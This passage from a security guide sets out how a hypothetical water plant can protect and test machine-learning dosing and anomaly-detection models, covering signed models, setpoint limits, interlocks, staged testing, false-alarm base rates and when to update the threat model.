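| Fallback to ordinary control | PLC | Crashed, overloaded or suspect models | Regular drills; less accurate dosing during use |
| Logs of inputs, outputs and versions | Application server; control server | Attacks that would otherwise leave no trace | Little storage, but regular staff time to review them |

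**Outbound-only transfer.** CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer with audited staging buffers for data that must reach the business network. A staging buffer is a holding area where staff can check outgoing data. At the example plant, the historian would send its records to the buffer, and the vendor would collect them from the business side without any connection into the plant. Because data can only flow out, model updates need a separate route. If an engineer spends half a day checking and installing each one, four updates a year take two working days. An urgent correction also has to wait until the engineer is on site.

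**Signed models.** The provenance checks from the earlier example add little delay when they work. But if a key expires or the vendor replaces one without warning, the server will reject a genuine update. The plant should keep the previous approved model available and leave the check on.

**Limits on setpoints.** The dosing PLC already rejects doses outside 1 to 3 milligrams per litre. The plant could also limit how quickly the dose changes. If the dose can fall by only 0.2 milligrams per litre every ten minutes, an intruder needs 80 minutes to lower it from 2.6 to 1, which gives staff and other alarms more time to react. The same limit on increases would be dangerous. If the river suddenly turned muddy, raising the dose from 1.6 to 2.6 would take 50 minutes, during which 250 cubic metres of water would pass with too little chlorine. The plant should therefore limit only decreases and accept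 that it will use slightly too much chlorine for a while after the river clears.

**Independent sensors.** A second chlorine sensor helps only if staff investigate when it disagrees with the first. If each sensor is wrong on one day in 100, independently of the other, at least one will be wrong on about seven days a year. If staff adjust one sensor to match the other, they may make both wrong.

**Fallback.** CISA and its partners want operators to include AI failures in their existing safety and incident procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. The example plant's procedure should state who can switch off automatic mode, which dose-to-flow ratios to use for clear and muddy water, and what to check before returning the model to service. An operator could run one shift a month without the model to stay in practice.

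The team can then decide which controls to require by output authority. Each row in the next table adds to the one above it.

| Output authority | Example | Additional controls |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Assistant; dosing model in advisory mode | Outbound-only transfer; logs; an independent measurement beside each recommendation |
| Raise an alarm | Anomaly detector | Fixed alarms from separate sensors; a heartbeat |
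| Change a setpoint | Dosing model in automatic mode | Signed models; PLC limits; a practised fallback; an independent interlock |
| Act directly on equipment | None at the example plant | Physical limits on the equipment; human approval for large changes |

The table gives minimum requirements, and the asset that hosts the model may justify more. For example, a model that only provides information may still need a signature check, because a malicious model file can run code when the server loads it.

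### Testing the controls

CISA and its partners recommend making the tests more realistic in stages. For the example plant, this could take four steps:

1. Testers alter copies of past readings on an isolated computer and record what the models do. They can run hundreds of cases a day, but the test doesn't show how the plant would respond.
2. They connect the models to a virtual PLC and a simulated tank. This shows whether the setpoint limits and fallback work.
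3. They replace the virtual PLC with a spare real one, while a computer still simulates the water. Engineers call this hardware in the loop. It can reveal delays and incompatible messages that the virtual version missed.
4. They run the model at the plant in advisory mode, without sending false readings to equipment that controls the town's water.

The past readings need protection too, because CISA and its partners warn against exposing production data in test systems.

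Each test needs a clear pass condition that testers write down beforehand:

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Replay clear-day readings while the simulated river is muddy | The independent chlorine sensor triggers the interlock before underdosed water leaves |
| Request a dose of 0.5 milligrams per litre | The PLC rejects and logs it |
| Stop the server that runs the models | The PLC switches to its fallback within two minutes and raises an alarm |
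| Change one byte of the model file | The server refuses to load the file |
| Change the gateway's chlorine reading | The interlock's own reading does not change |

The last test checks for a shared sensor and takes only a few minutes. It could keep the plant from relying on an interlock that an intruder can switch off.

Testers should measure the chlorine in the simulated water as well as the model's error. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) observes that attacks against models and failures of whole physical systems have largely been studied separately, so their combined effects are poorly understood.

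**How many tests are enough?** Test results can replace some of the guesses in the ranking. If 12 of 20 replay attacks go unnoticed, the estimated chance of an attack going unnoticed is 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.81. With the same 0.02 chance of intrusion, the yearly chance of success without an interlock is between about 0.007 and 0.016. Twenty tests are therefore enough to justify keeping the replay near the top of the list.

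Proving that an interlock is reliable takes far more tests. If it passes 20 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 14%, using the same calculation as for the assistant's injection tests. To show a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence, the plant would need 299 tests without a failure. A testbed can repeat the electronic part of the test automatically, but few plants will close a large outlet valve 299 times. The team could use the manufacturer's reliability data for the valve and its own tests for the wiring and sensor. Neither covers an attacker who interferes with the interlock, so the team still has to trace who can reach it.

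### The cost of false alarms

A detector can pass all its tests and still be useless in the control room. Suppose it makes one decision a minute and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it produces

525,600 × 0.001 ≈ 526 false alarms a year

If the plant suffers one attack a year and the detector catches 90% of attacks, it detects an average of 0.9 attacks a year. Only about one alarm in 585 is real. At ten minutes each, checking the false alarms takes about 88 hours a year, and operators might reasonably start to dismiss alarms.

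One attack a year is also a pessimistic assumption. At the earlier estimate of 0.02 intrusions a year, the detector would detect 0.018 a year, or one for about every 29,000 false alarms. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, a comparison that a vendor's claim of "99.9% accuracy" doesn't provide.

The plant can reduce the number of false alarms by automatically checking each alarm against an independent sensor. Suppose there is one attack a year, and the second check wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms and correctly confirms 95% of real ones. The plant then has about 26 false alarms and 0.86 detections a year, so about one alarm in 32 is real. Operators would get about one alarm every two weeks, which they can investigate properly. As with the interlock, the calculation fails if both checks use the same sensor.

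Requiring several abnormal readings in a row before raising an alarm delays every real alarm and does little to prevent false alarms from dirty sensors, which usually stay wrong for hours.

If 20 of the 526 alarms reveal worn meters or leaking valves, the detector may still be worth having as a maintenance tool, even if it never catches an attacker. The plant should count these alarms separately when it decides whether to keep the detector. Each alarm should also show which reading caused it and what value the model expected, so that an operator knows which instrument to check first.

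CISA and its partners suggest that plants can move from fixed safety thresholds to anomaly detection as their operators gain experience. The example plant should start with a few fixed limits that staff trust, and run the detector silently for several months before turning on its alarms. This would show the real false alarm rate, but the detector would not alert staff to any attack during the trial.

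### Signs of a poor threat model

A threat model can look complete and still be little help in choosing controls. These are some common warning signs:

- The highest-ranked threats all require advanced ML skills, and none starts with a stolen password.
- The ranking has exact probabilities but no sources or ranges for them.
- The team counts two safeguards as independent without having checked their sensors, power supplies and network connections.
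- The document lists techniques for each model but doesn't state what the model's output can do.
- Every threat leads to the same control, usually a product that the plant had already planned to buy.
- Operators and maintenance staff have never read it. They are the people most likely to know that an alarm has been disconnected for months.

CISA and its partners recommend regular updates to the threat model to cover attacks specific to AI. A plant should also revise it whenever the system changes, such as when the dosing model is given different permissions, because the next scheduled review may be months away.

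| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A model gains more output authority | Its required controls, before the change takes effect |
| Staff retrain or replace a model | Test results, alarm thresholds and the saved fallback version |
| A technician moves or replaces a sensor | Whether safeguards still have separate inputs |
| The vendor reports an intrusion | Every model and dataset from the affected period |
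| Agencies warn of attacks on equipment the plant uses | The estimated chance of intrusion and whether outsiders can reach that equipment |
| False alarms double, or operators start ignoring them | Drift, sensor faults and possible tampering |
| Someone confirms an attack on a plant's own model | The evidence and ranking for similar threats |

The Siemens advisory is an example of the fifth event. If the example plant used one of the targeted PLCs, the team should have checked the same day whether the PLC was exposed to the internet and, if so, raised the estimate of 0.02. The team could have left the rest of the ranking for the next meeting.
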